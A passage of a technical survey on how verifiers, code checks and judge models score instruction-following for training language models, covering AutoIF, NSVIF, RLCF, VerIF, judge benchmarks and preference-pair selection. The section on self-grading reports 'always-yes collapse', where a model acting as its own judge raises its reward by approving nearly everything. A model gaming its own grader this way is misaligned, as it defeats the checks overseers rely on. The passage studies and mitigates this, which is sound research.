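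The quality of the data depended heavily on the model that generated it. Data from GPT-4 improved Qwen2-7B's IFEval score by 16 points, compared with 4.5 for data from Qwen2-72B. Of the three models used to generate data, GPT-4 also had the highest score on a coding benchmark, with 87.5 compared with 73.9 for Qwen2-72B and 70.4 for LLaMA3-70B. This fits the idea that better code makes better training data, but GPT-4 probably also wrote better instructions and responses.

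For Qwen2-7B trained on data from Qwen2-72B, removing the agreement filter lowered the IFEval score by 3.0 points, removing the query-match filter lowered it by 2.4, and removing back-translation lowered it by 1.7. Removing all three lowered it by 3.8 points, most of the 4.5-point gain. These experiments measure the filters' effect on the trained model, not how many of the surviving functions are correct.

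### Learning checks from labelled outcomes

AutoIF checks generated functions and generated tests against each other. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) instead uses an outside standard, a set of model responses each labeled as a success or failure. It searches for a small set of Python checks that reproduces those labels when a response must pass every check.

A language model proposes several initial sets of checks. At each step, the system picks a promising set, and a model acting as critic looks at examples of its false positives and false negatives and diagnoses the causes. Another call to the model then writes up to three revised sets. The system chooses which set to revise next using

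F1 + α · exploration − β · size + γ · feasibility.

F1 measures agreement with the labels by combining the share of accepted responses that were successes with the share of successes that the checks accepted. The exploration term favours sets that the search has rarely revised, and the size term penalizes sets with many functions. Feasibility is 1 if the set gets more than half of the successes and more than half of the failures right, and 0 otherwise, which discourages sets that accept or reject nearly everything. After 20 steps, the final sets contained between one and six functions.

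On IFBench, with GPT-4.1's responses, the search improved every initial set of checks. The F1 of the set written by Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 29.4 to 81.5 out of 100, but the sets written by the other four models ended between 39.5 and 59.1, which is too low for a dependable verifier. These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the same labelled responses that guided the search. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied Gemini's set unchanged to another model's responses, its F1 was 79.5. That is good evidence that the checks aren't tied to one model's style, although the prompts were the same.

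AutoPyVerifier needs a label for every response in its development set. In these experiments, the benchmarks' own evaluators supplied the labels, so nobody had to annotate the responses. For IFBench, the system was therefore searching for checks that already existed as code. For a new kind of constraint, a person or another trusted source would have to provide the labels. The method also uses a language model to extract information from each response before the Python functions run, which can introduce errors.

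### Checking as constraint solving

Both systems prepare their checks in advance, whereas NSVIF builds a verifier for each instruction it receives (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*). It treats the task as a constraint-satisfaction problem, which means checking whether a set of facts makes a logical formula true.

Suppose the instruction is "Write in a positive tone, and include a table or a list". NSVIF uses a language model to extract three constraints and combine them into the formula *tone AND (table OR list)*. The model classifies the table and list as hard constraints and writes short Python programs to check them. It classifies the tone as a soft constraint and writes a question about it for a judge model. Z3, a standard logic solver, then evaluates the formula. If the judge finds the tone positive and the code finds a list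 but no table, the formula is true and the response passes. When a response fails, NSVIF reports which constraint it violated.

The formula can express conditional constraints as implications. A logical implication is true whenever its condition is false, so a response that never triggers the condition passes. AGENTIF excludes this kind of pass from its scores.

NSVIF needs no human labels to run. To evaluate it, Su and colleagues built a benchmark of 820 instructions, each paired with a response. Of the responses, 391 satisfy the instruction and 429 violate it. GPT-4.1 as a plain judge accepted 347 of the 429 violating responses, while NSVIF, using the same model, accepted 23. NSVIF wrongly rejected 18 of the 391 good responses, compared with 2 for the plain judge, which accepted most responses of either kind.

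Much of the improvement came from the generated code. When Su and colleagues kept the logical formula but had the model judge every constraint directly, F1 fell from 94.8 to 84.0. GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting.

The language model caused most of the remaining errors. In all 23 false positives, GPT-4.1 altered the response while passing it to the checking program, and the altered text satisfied the instruction. Using ordinary code to pass the original text could prevent this. Of the 18 false negatives, 12 were misjudgements of meaning, and 4 occurred because the model failed to write a working program and NSVIF fell back on the judge.

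The method also needs a capable model. With the small GPT-4o-mini, F1 was 37.3, compared with 66.6 when the same model was used as a plain judge. The model sorted constraints wrongly in 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, it tried to verify that a text was about education by searching for the word "education". The benchmark is also fairly narrow. It covers English writing tasks, with eight types of constraint checked by code and two, tone and topic, checked by the judge.

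### Defects in handwritten checkers

Handwritten checkers have errors too, even in widely used benchmarks. An IFEval test consists of a prompt, a checking function and the function's arguments, and any two of them can fail to match. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used manual review and reports from other users to correct such errors before building an extended version of the benchmark in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. Their list of corrections covers 49 of the 541 prompts, or 9%.

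Most of these corrections are minor. In 29 cases, the checker for all-capital or all-lowercase text also required English, which the prompt hadn't mentioned, but a model that replies in English to an English prompt meets that requirement anyway.

Other errors make the verdict wrong or meaningless. Five prompts contradict their stored arguments. One of them requires the letter "o" at least six times, but its stored argument is "less than" six, so a response that follows the prompt fails. Six more prompts are impossible to satisfy, such as one that requires the model to use no commas while repeating a sentence that contains them. The function that counts letters handled only a to z, so it couldn't check responses to a prompt that required the character "#" at least four times.

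The five contradictory prompts and the six impossible ones make up 2% of the benchmark. They mattered little when GPT-4 failed a quarter of the prompts. But GPT-5 fails only about 4%, even on the corrected version, so errors of this size can now distort comparisons between the best models.

Models can help find such mismatches. Dong, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini each prompt with the source code of its checking function and asked whether the test was valid. It flagged 2,997 of the 3,000 tests they deliberately corrupted, though natural errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

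In 2026, Anand and Chattaraj audited 19 of their 22 checkers against about 500 human labels from annotators who hadn't seen the checkers' verdicts. Eighteen matched the labels exactly. The exception, which checked for at least two named sources, wrongly rejected three of 15 responses. This isn't surprising, since recognizing a source in free text is harder for code than counting bullet points.

The perfect agreement came after Anand and Chattaraj fixed a bug that the audit had exposed, then rescored the responses. The check for a title of at most ten words had counted the line that opens a code block as a short title. The samples were also small, averaging about 26 labels per checker. With 26 matches out of 26, a true error rate of up to about 11% is plausible at the 95% confidence level. Anand and Chattaraj only spot-checked the other three verifiers.

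An earlier pilot audit had already led to more lenient checkers, which ignore capitalization in headings, accept any list marker and strip the code block markers around JSON. These changes reversed 8% of the verdicts, which suggests that much of a checker's accuracy depends on small formatting decisions that the instruction doesn't cover.

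## Checking constraints with models

Checking a soft constraint requires a trained model, called a model-based verifier. The simplest kind scores how similar two texts are. Most recent systems instead use a language model as a judge.

### Scoring how similar two texts are

A good summary may share few phrases with its article, so Wang and colleagues scored relevance with BERTScore, a metric built on the language model BERT. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced the metric to compare a machine's output, such as a translation, with a version that a person wrote.

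BERT turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects what the token means in its context. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. For an article with tokens x₁ to xₙ and a summary with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, BERTScore-Recall is

R = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The formula matches each article token to the most similar token in the summary and averages the similarities. Wang and colleagues used this average as the CSR, with the article in place of the usual human-written reference.

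Suppose the article contains "The council rejected the plan on Monday", and the policy outputs "The council approved the plan on Tuesday". Five of the seven words have exact matches. "Rejected" and "approved" are opposites, but they appear in similar contexts, so their vectors are close, as are those for "Monday" and "Tuesday". If the exact matches score 0.98 and the other two words score 0.90, recall is (5 × 0.98 + 2 × 0.90) / 7 = 0.96. A correct summary such as "Councillors turned the plan down" would probably score lower, because nothing in it resembles "Monday".

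Zhang and colleagues found errors of this kind in their own tests. They ranked 560 pairs of translations and references by similarity, using both human ratings and BERTScore. One translation had "English" where the reference had "German language". That pair ranked 558th by human ratings, near the bottom, but 131st by BERTScore. Another translation replaced Monday with Tuesday, and its pair ranked 413th by human ratings but 135th by BERTScore.

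Negation causes similar trouble. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) review several studies in which scores from BERTScore and related metrics barely fell when a sentence gained or lost a "not". They then fine-tuned two metrics on about 30,000 sentence pairs, in negated and paraphrased versions, which made both far more sensitive to negation. So training can repair this weakness once a developer knows about it.

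Recall also rewards copying. If the summary is the whole article, every token matches itself and the score is 1. Adding an invented sentence to a summary barely lowers the score, since the article's tokens keep their matches. Precision compares each summary token with the article, so it penalizes additions. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of metrics for factual consistency, scored texts against their source and reported the precision variant because it had done better in preliminary experiments. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planted errors in good texts and checked whether the scores fell. BERTScore's recall variant failed when they replaced the text with a copy of the source, and its precision variant failed when they cut the text short.

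A similarity scorer can therefore help train a policy to write summaries about the right subject, but it is a poor check on whether those summaries are true.

### RLCF: a checklist for every instruction

A judge can answer a direct question, such as whether a summary names the right day. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) turn each instruction into a list of yes-or-no questions and have a judge score the response on each one. They call the method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), although it trains with DPO.

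RLCF builds its checklists from flawed answers, because a model asked directly for an instruction's requirements may only restate the instruction. Four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, each answer the instruction, which gives responses of varying quality. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then reads these responses, lists the ways a response could fail, and gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100.

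One user asked how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service. The checklist items were whether the text explains the effects (weight 100), covers several of them (80), and is concise (75). The user hadn't asked for a concise answer, so the last item isn't a necessary constraint, and a long but excellent answer would lose points for it.

Viswanathan and colleagues compared the two kinds of checklist by hand on 50 instructions. They preferred the ones based on flawed answers in 56% of cases and the direct ones in 38%. The biggest difference was in how often an item tested a single thing, which was 90% for checklists based on flawed answers and 68% for direct ones. Training with direct checklists made the policy slightly worse on IFEval, while training with those based on flawed answers improved it.

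RLCF builds a preference pair by sampling two responses from the policy. The 72B judge scores each response from 0 to 100 on every checklist item. A single sampled score is noisy, so RLCF samples 25 and takes their mean. If code can check the item exactly, the model also writes a short program that returns 0 or 100, and RLCF averages this result with the judge's score. RLCF does not run AutoIF's tests on the generated code. The response's total score is the average of its item scores, weighted by importance.

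For the instruction "make a sentence with 'dense'", the checklist asked whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75). Suppose the policy's two responses get these scores:

| | Judge, "contains the word" | Code, "contains the word" | Judge, "coherent sentence" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response with "dense" | 90 | 100 | 80 | 88.6 |
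| Response without it | 40 | 0 | 90 | 50.0 |

The first total is (100 × 95 + 75 × 80) / 175. The response without the word still gets 20 points out of 100 for containing it, because the judge's mistaken score of 40 and the code's correct score of 0 are weighted equally.

RLCF keeps only the 40% of response pairs that differ most on at least one checklist item, then trains on them with DPO. Viswanathan and colleagues applied it to instructions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They generated checklists for 130,000 of these instructions and gave every checklist the same additional requirement about addressing the request.

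RLCF was compared with four other ways of labelling pairs. Two used reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, which rank highly on RewardBench, a test of how well a model predicts which response is better. The other two used the same 72B judge without a checklist. In one, the judge rated four fixed qualities, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, from 1 to 5. In the other, it gave each response an overall score, using 25 samples and nearly the same prompt as RLCF. InFoBench tests open-ended constraints, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a response beats a GPT-4 model's on general requests.

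| Labels from | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 75.0 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 75.8 | 79.4 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 73.8 | 81.2 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge, four fixed qualities | 71.5 | 80.8 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Judge, overall score | 73.0 | 81.5 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with checklist | 77.3 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

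RLCF was the only method that improved every score, and it was best on all three tests of constraints. Skywork did better on the two general tests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. RLCF's gain on IFEval appears under loose scoring, but under strict scoring the score rose only from 72.5 to 72.6.

The judge and the code both contributed. RLCF raised the share of FollowBench prompts with every constraint satisfied from 71.4% to 75.3%. The share was 73.8% without the code and 73.6% without the judge. But when RLCF started from a base model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, it did better on FollowBench without the code, so averaging in a program's verdict doesn't always help.

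The judge uses most of the compute. Grading the filtered data took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Using five samples per score instead of 25 cut this to 40 hours. Results on IFEval and InFoBench were about as good, but the gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

### VerIF: code for hard constraints, a reasoning model for soft ones

In VerIF, Peng and colleagues give each constraint to only one kind of verifier. Code checks length, format and keywords, and a judge checks everything else. The judge is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering.

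Peng et al. chose this division after testing how well verifiers could pick which of two responses follows an instruction better. The pairs come from their IFBench, which is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name by Pyatkin and colleagues. The table shows how often each verifier picked correctly when the worse response violated only hard constraints or only soft ones.

| Verifier | Hard | Soft |
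|---|---|---|
| Code | 60.6% | 13.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 31.5% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 19.7% | 45.3% |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 48.1% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so most of these figures look very low. This is probably because a verifier often gives both responses the same verdict, and a tie counts as a failure. For example, code that can't test style will usually return a tie on a pair that differs only in style. The judges did worst on keywords and length, which require counting. Peng and colleagues conclude that advanced models can reliably verify soft constraints, but 48.1% only weakly supports that conclusion.

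To build the training prompts, Peng and colleagues have a model read a response from a published dataset and list constraints that the response satisfies. They then add these constraints to the original instruction. Impossible combinations are rare because at least one response should already satisfy the whole set. Scripts set the length limits from the response's length, because models often misjudge it. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then writes code to check the hard constraints. Peng and colleagues reviewed this code by hand and found almost no errors. The dataset has about 22,000 instructions, and roughly 78% of the constraints are soft.

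The reward is the average of two scores. The code returns 1 if the response satisfies all the hard constraints and 0 otherwise, and the judge does the same for all the soft constraints in a single pass. The reward can therefore be only 0, 0.5 or 1, and a response that breaks one of four soft constraints gets no more credit than one that breaks all four. Training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each response with others to the same prompt, here in groups of 16.

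Peng and colleagues started from the version of Tülu 3 that had received only supervised fine-tuning. VerIF raised the share of IFEval prompts for which the model satisfied every constraint, under strict scoring, from 68.4% to 84.5%. The finished Tülu 3, trained from the same starting point with about 271,000 preference pairs and rule-based rewards, scored 79.7%. VerIF also raised scores in settings absent from its training data, from 40.3 to 54.0 on the third turn of Multi-IF's multilingual conversations and from 33.2 to 54.7 on SysBench, which tests whether models follow standing instructions from a developer. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge stayed about the same or rose slightly.

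They also repeated the training with parts of the verifier removed. CFBench, in the last column, covers a broad range of constraint types.

| Verifier during training | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B for both | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| QwQ-32B for soft, hard unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
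| Code for hard, soft unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

Training on hard constraints alone did worst on all three tests and lowered the CFBench score below its starting point. It even did slightly worse on IFEval than training on soft constraints alone, although IFEval contains only hard constraints. Using the judge to check every constraint came within three points of the full system, despite the judge's poor accuracy on hard constraints in the pairwise test. Noisy verdicts can evidently still be useful when training averages over many responses.

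QwQ-32B took about 180 seconds to grade a batch on eight H800 GPUs, roughly 80% of each training step. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to reproduce about 130,000 of its judgments. The smaller judge takes 120 seconds per batch on one GPU. Policies trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 for policies trained with QwQ-32B and 77.1 for those trained with the same small model before this training.

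### How accurate judges are

GPT-4o made the labels in Peng et al.'s IFBench, so that test partly measures agreement with another model. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses labels made by people. It has 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each, including conversations with several turns and standing instructions from a developer. Sixteen language models wrote the 6,011 responses, and all the responses to one instruction came from the same model, so differences in writing style matter less.

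For constraints without a checking script, two of 22 college students judged each response, and an inspector resolved disagreements. One response counts as better than another only if it satisfies every constraint that the other satisfies and at least one more. This rule avoids deciding whether a missed word limit is worse than the wrong tone. Annotators then reviewed every such comparison, and Wen and colleagues kept the 71% that two people independently confirmed.

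They tested 22 judges on two measures. The first is an F1 score for how well a judge identifies violated constraints. The second is Kendall's correlation between the judge's ranking of the responses and the true ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.6 means the judge orders 80% of the pairs correctly.

| Judge, given the list of constraints | F1 on violations | Ranking |
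|---|---|---|
| Separate group of annotators | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.455 | 0.356 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.251 | 0.181 |

The last two rows are the judges used in VerIF and RLCF. Both are much weaker than the best model tested, and the difference between the two is consistent with Peng and colleagues' finding that using QwQ-32B as the judge produces a better policy. Stronger judges than Gemini-3-Pro now exist, so the gap between the best models and human annotators has probably shrunk.

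Nearly all the judges scored well at recognizing satisfied constraints, but this was easy because 75% of the constraints in the benchmark were satisfied. A judge that always answered "yes" would get an F1 of about 0.85 on satisfied constraints, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct got 0.84. Its errors are mostly missed violations, which may matter little in RLCF because it averages 25 graded scores and discards the pairs of responses with the closest scores.

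The judges were better at checking constraints on numbers and format than constraints on style or on fitting a described situation, where they also trailed people most. They did worse when instructions had more constraints and when the responses came from stronger models. Extra computation helped somewhat. GLM-4.6, an open model, scored 0.42, compared with 0.28 when Wen and colleagues turned off its reasoning and 0.48 when they took a majority vote of five verdicts.

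### One question or many

Judges did worse when they compared whole responses without a list of constraints. Gemini-3-Flash dropped from 0.57 to 0.51 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 0.18 to 0.05. None of the dedicated reward models, which can score only whole responses, reached 0.2.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) gives a statistical reason to ask a judge several questions instead of one. A single yes-or-no verdict is scored 0 or 1, so its variance can be as high as 1/4. If a judge answers K questions and its errors are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K). With five questions, the upper bound falls from 0.25 to 0.05. In practice, a judge that misreads a response will probably get several questions about it wrong, so the real reduction is smaller.

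Splitting the question into a checklist also changes what the reward measures. A response that satisfies four of five requirements gets 0.8, even if the user can't use it without the fifth. So a checklist helps if it reduces noise by more than the partial credit increases bias.

Dash and colleagues tested this by training Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 56,339 prompts with the kinds of constraints used in IFEval. Before this training, the model scored 73.9% on IFEval. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, training with the checklist raised the score to 84.2%, and training with a single overall verdict raised it to 80.8%. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the checklist no longer had an advantage, scoring 85.0% against 85.6% for the single verdict. This is expected from the statistical argument, because a more accurate judge leaves less noise to average out.

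Because code can check all of these constraints, the experiment also shows how much the judge's errors lowered the policy's score. In shorter runs with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the policy reached 75.1% when it had written the checklists itself before training and 82.4% when DeepSeek-R1 had written them. It reached 85.9% when the checklists were the true constraints, and 87.2% when code checked those constraints instead of the judge. A good checklist therefore mattered more than an exact verifier, at least for requirements this simple.

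### A model that grades itself

GPT-OSS-20B is about three times the size of the policy it graded. Using the policy as its own judge would take less compute, and it may be the only option for a developer whose policy is already the best model available.

Dash and colleagues first used one network as both policy and judge without any safeguards, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. With a separate judge, a policy can raise its reward only by writing responses that the judge already scores highly. With a shared network, a training update can also raise the reward by making the network answer "yes" more often, and the training objective treats both changes the same way. Eventually the judge approves almost everything, so good and bad responses earn the same reward and the policy has nothing left to learn from. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse".

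Their system, Soft-SVeRL, prevents it with three additions:

- The network also trains as a judge on examples whose correct verdicts are already known.
- It trains on its own recent verdicts too, but only where repeated samples mostly agree.
- A penalty lowers the rate of "yes" answers on responses that failed the checklist overall.

With eight votes per question, this version reached 77.0% after 100 steps. The gain is small, and the known verdicts are labels that a person or some other source has to provide.

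Self-grading can also fail without collapse. In another run, the judge was a frozen copy of the starting policy, so training couldn't make it more lenient. After 200 steps the policy scored 73.8%, the same as before. Using GPT-OSS-20B to grade the same checklists produced a gain of 8.5 points. The frozen copy's verdicts apparently added too little to what the policy's responses already reflected. Self-grading can work only where a model judges better than it writes, and Command R7B barely did for these constraints.

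### Facts and refusals

Judges and similar scorers can also check requirements that aren't in the prompt, such as truthfulness. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian et al., 2023) builds preference pairs for long answers without human labels. It estimates the truthfulness of each claim in a response, averages the estimates, and prefers the response with the higher average. The estimates come either from comparing claims with reference texts or from the model's own confidence. Using confidence requires no outside source, but it can't expose false claims in which the model is highly confident.

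*FLAME* (2024) applies the reference-based approach to biographies. A model writes ten biographies of each person, and FActScore rates their factuality. Each person's ten biographies form 45 pairs, so the 4,950 biographies yield up to 22,275 preference pairs before ties are removed.

If a response's score is an average over its claims, a biography with one safe claim can score 100%. The average also gives the whole response a single label, although a preferred response may contain false sentences and a rejected one may contain true sentences. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses the single-label problem by scoring every sentence and training only on the correct sentences of the preferred response and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. For summaries, *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) takes its preference labels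 from several imperfect metrics, then trains with DPO.

Another unstated requirement is that a model should refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI wrote the behaviour they wanted as short rules. For example, a refusal shouldn't be judgmental. A language model grades each response against the rules, and reinforcement learning adds the result to an ordinary reward model's score. The method reached an F1 of 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. When the policy on refusals changes, developers can edit a rule instead of collecting new labels.

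For safety, the developer has to supply the rules. A user who asks for something dangerous won't include a requirement to refuse, so a checklist drawn from the instruction won't contain one. On the safety part of RewardBench, RLCF scored the better response higher 71.4% of the time, compared with 90.5% for ArmoRM and 93.0% for Skywork. Viswanathan and colleagues don't offer RLCF as a substitute for safety training.

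### Whether a judge replaces human labels

None of these judges needs a new human label for each response, but the judges were themselves trained using human labels. Viswanathan and colleagues say that almost all of today's models are trained first on annotators' responses and then on feedback about good and bad ones. Their 72B judge may be passing on what it learned from people, in which case RLCF would be a way to reuse old labels.

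The paper's baselines are evidence against the simplest version of this view, that the judge just transfers its general taste. The paper compares four ways of using the 72B model to teach the same policy. Imitating the model's responses lowered the policy's IFEval score from 75.0 to 66.9. Training on its ratings of four fixed qualities lowered the score to 71.5, and training on its overall scores lowered it to 73.0. Only the checklist raised it, to 77.3. If the judge were just transferring its taste, the overall scores should have worked about as well as the checklist. The checklist has the judge answer questions specific to the instruction, and many of these, such as whether a text is in Spanish, leave little room for taste.

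Checklists do not give a judge the ability it needs, however. The policy learned nothing from the frozen copy of Command R7B, which had the same checklists as GPT-OSS-20B. Running code gives information that a model lacks, such as the exact number of words, which is probably why large models improved on AutoIF data that they had written themselves. A judge that reads a response gets no such outside information, so most of the gains in RLCF and VerIF come from transferring knowledge from a stronger model to a weaker one. That is useful for building small models, but offers little guidance on how to train the strongest ones.

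For matters of taste, such as whether a reply is friendly enough, the verdict also depends on whose judgements the judge model learned from. Judge models can also be biased towards text from particular models. He et al. found that scorers built on BART and T5 gave higher scores to text from generators built on the same model. This bias matters less within a preference pair, because both responses come from the same policy.

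Developers therefore still need human labels to find out whether a judge can be trusted. Wen and colleagues needed 22 annotators and several rounds of checking to show that judges miss so many violations. But a developer needs labels only for a test set, and can then use the judge on any number of training responses, as long as they resemble those in the test set.

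## From sampled responses to preference labels and training updates

After building a verifier to score responses, a developer still has to decide which responses to sample, how to turn their scores into labels, and how to use those labels to update the policy. These choices can change a model's IFEval score by several points, even with the same verifier.

### Sampling responses that differ in score

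Wang and colleagues look for responses that the policy is likely to generate and that differ clearly in constraint satisfaction rate (CSR). If two scores are close, even a person may not be able to tell which response is better. If the policy would almost never generate the rejected response, making it rarer changes little.

Wang and colleagues generated the responses with diverse beam search. Ordinary beam search builds several responses in parallel and keeps the most probable ones, which often differ by only a word or two. The diverse version splits the responses into groups and lowers a token's score if earlier groups chose it at the same position. Wang and colleagues used four groups of one response each, with a penalty of 1.

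Suppose all four groups have generated "person," for Frida Kahlo. The policy assigns the next word probabilities of 0.6 for "artist", 0.3 for "painter" and 0.02 for "athlete". The search compares their logarithms, which are −0.5, −1.2 and −3.9. The first group picks "artist". For the second group, the penalty lowers "artist" to −1.5, so that group picks "painter", which isn't on the list of types. "Athlete" is too improbable for any group to pick. The search has found one response that passes and one that fails, both of which the policy is quite likely to generate.

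Most later systems draw random samples instead, and then getting both outcomes is a matter of luck. Let p be the probability that a single response passes. If the samples are independent, all n of them pass with probability pⁿ and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of getting at least one pass and one fail is therefore

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that one response passes | 2 samples | 4 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
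|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% or 90% | 18% | 34% | 81% | over 99% |
| 1% or 99% | 2% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 0% or 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the policy always fails or always passes a prompt, no number of samples will produce a preference. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that choosing prompts carefully can only shift sampling to those the policy sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

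According to *Knapsack RL* (2025), a prompt with a 1% pass rate needs 100 samples on average to produce both a success and a failure, and 229 samples for a 90% chance of producing both. *Knapsack RL* keeps such prompts, even though dropping them would save compute, because the policy often learns most by turning failures into successes. It divides the sampling budget unevenly among prompts.

A developer with a fixed sampling budget also has to choose between more prompts and more samples per prompt. With 64 samples and a pass rate of 10%, four prompts with 16 samples each produce 3.3 mixed groups on average, while 16 prompts with four samples each produce 5.5. But a mixed group of four usually contains only one success, so the policy has just one successful response to learn from for that prompt. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that such updates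 are noisier, because the variance of the average over the successes is inversely proportional to their number.

Another remedy, which Wang and colleagues call warm-up, is to raise the pass rate before the main training starts. They used 1,000 labelled examples for the temporal questions, which their base model couldn't answer sensibly, and 100 for one version of the summarization experiment. If warm-up raises the pass rate from 1% to 10%, the chance that four samples include both a pass and a failure rises from 4% to 34%.

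For summaries, warm-up probably helps for a different reason. BERTScore almost never gives two summaries exactly the same score, so there is almost always a winner. But ACT also trains the policy to imitate the winner, which will be a bad summary if all the sampled summaries are bad.

Developers can also start with easier prompts, which requires no labels. If a response satisfies each of five constraints independently with probability 0.6, it satisfies all five only about 8% of the time. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) describes a curriculum that adds constraints to an instruction step by step. A policy trained on the full instructions from the start received sparser rewards and learned less.

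### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

When a prompt has several constraints, the verifier can average their scores or, like the entity-typing verifier, take the minimum. If each constraint scores 0 or 1, the minimum is an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose three responses satisfy five, four and none of a prompt's five constraints:

| Constraints satisfied | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
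| 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average ranks all three responses, while the minimum gives the second and third the same score. If the policy never satisfied all five constraints at once, the minimum would provide no signal.

An all-or-nothing reward can still work better. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared the two rules in reinforcement learning with rubrics. The all-or-nothing reward gave an overall score of 58.1, the fraction of criteria satisfied gave 53.6, and an equal mix gave 55.7. One suggested reason is that benchmarks also tend to require every constraint, so the all-or-nothing reward matches how the model is scored. A second suggestion, that partial credit passes on more of the judge's errors, is doubtful because one mistaken verdict out of five changes the average by 0.2 but can change an all-or-nothing reward from 1 to 0.

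*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) instead uses the fraction of criteria satisfied, arguing that it gives a denser signal. Its prompts have 10 to 40 criteria each. If a response had an independent 90% chance of satisfying each of 40 criteria, it would satisfy all of them only 1.5% of the time. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore probably better when the policy already satisfies every criterion often, and partial credit is probably better when it rarely does.

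Averaging also trades constraints off against one another. If one response satisfies the first two of three constraints and another satisfies only the third, the first response gets the higher average, even if the third constraint mattered most. A developer could avoid this by applying the rule from Wen and colleagues' benchmark to training pairs, so that one response beats another only if it is at least as good on every constraint and better on at least one.

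The rule discards many pairs, however. Suppose each response satisfies each of m constraints with probability 1/2, independently. On any one constraint, the first response is at least as good as the second in three of the four possible outcomes, and the two are equal in two of the four. One response is therefore better under this rule with probability

2 × [(3/4)ᵐ − (1/2)ᵐ].

One way to label a pair of responses is to prefer one only if it passes every constraint the other passes and at least one more. Another is to prefer the response with the higher average score across constraints. If each response passes each constraint independently with probability 1/2, the first rule labels 41% of pairs with five constraints and 11% with ten, while the average labels 75% and 82%. Both rules always prefer a response that passes every constraint to one that fails any.

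### Which pairs train best

RLCF keeps only the 40% of pairs that differ most on some checklist item, which assumes that a model learns more from pairs with large gaps. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption directly in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*. They wrote 23 code-checkable constraints that differ from IFEval's and generated 48,000 prompts with four, five or six constraints each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and code counted how many constraints each response satisfied. Kim and colleagues then selected pairs of responses by their scores and trained the same model on them with DPO. They kept the number of pairs and prompts fixed within each comparison.

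The table shows results for training prompts with four constraints. The last column shows scores on a harder test, which Kim and colleagues built by putting four IFEval constraints in each prompt. Both tests count a response as correct only if it satisfies every constraint.

| Preferred response satisfies | Rejected response satisfies | IFEval | Four-constraint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | 71.7 | 27.8 |
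| 4 | 1 | 79.2 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 77.4 | 37.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 74.1 | 33.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 79.0 | 39.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 78.7 | 38.5 |
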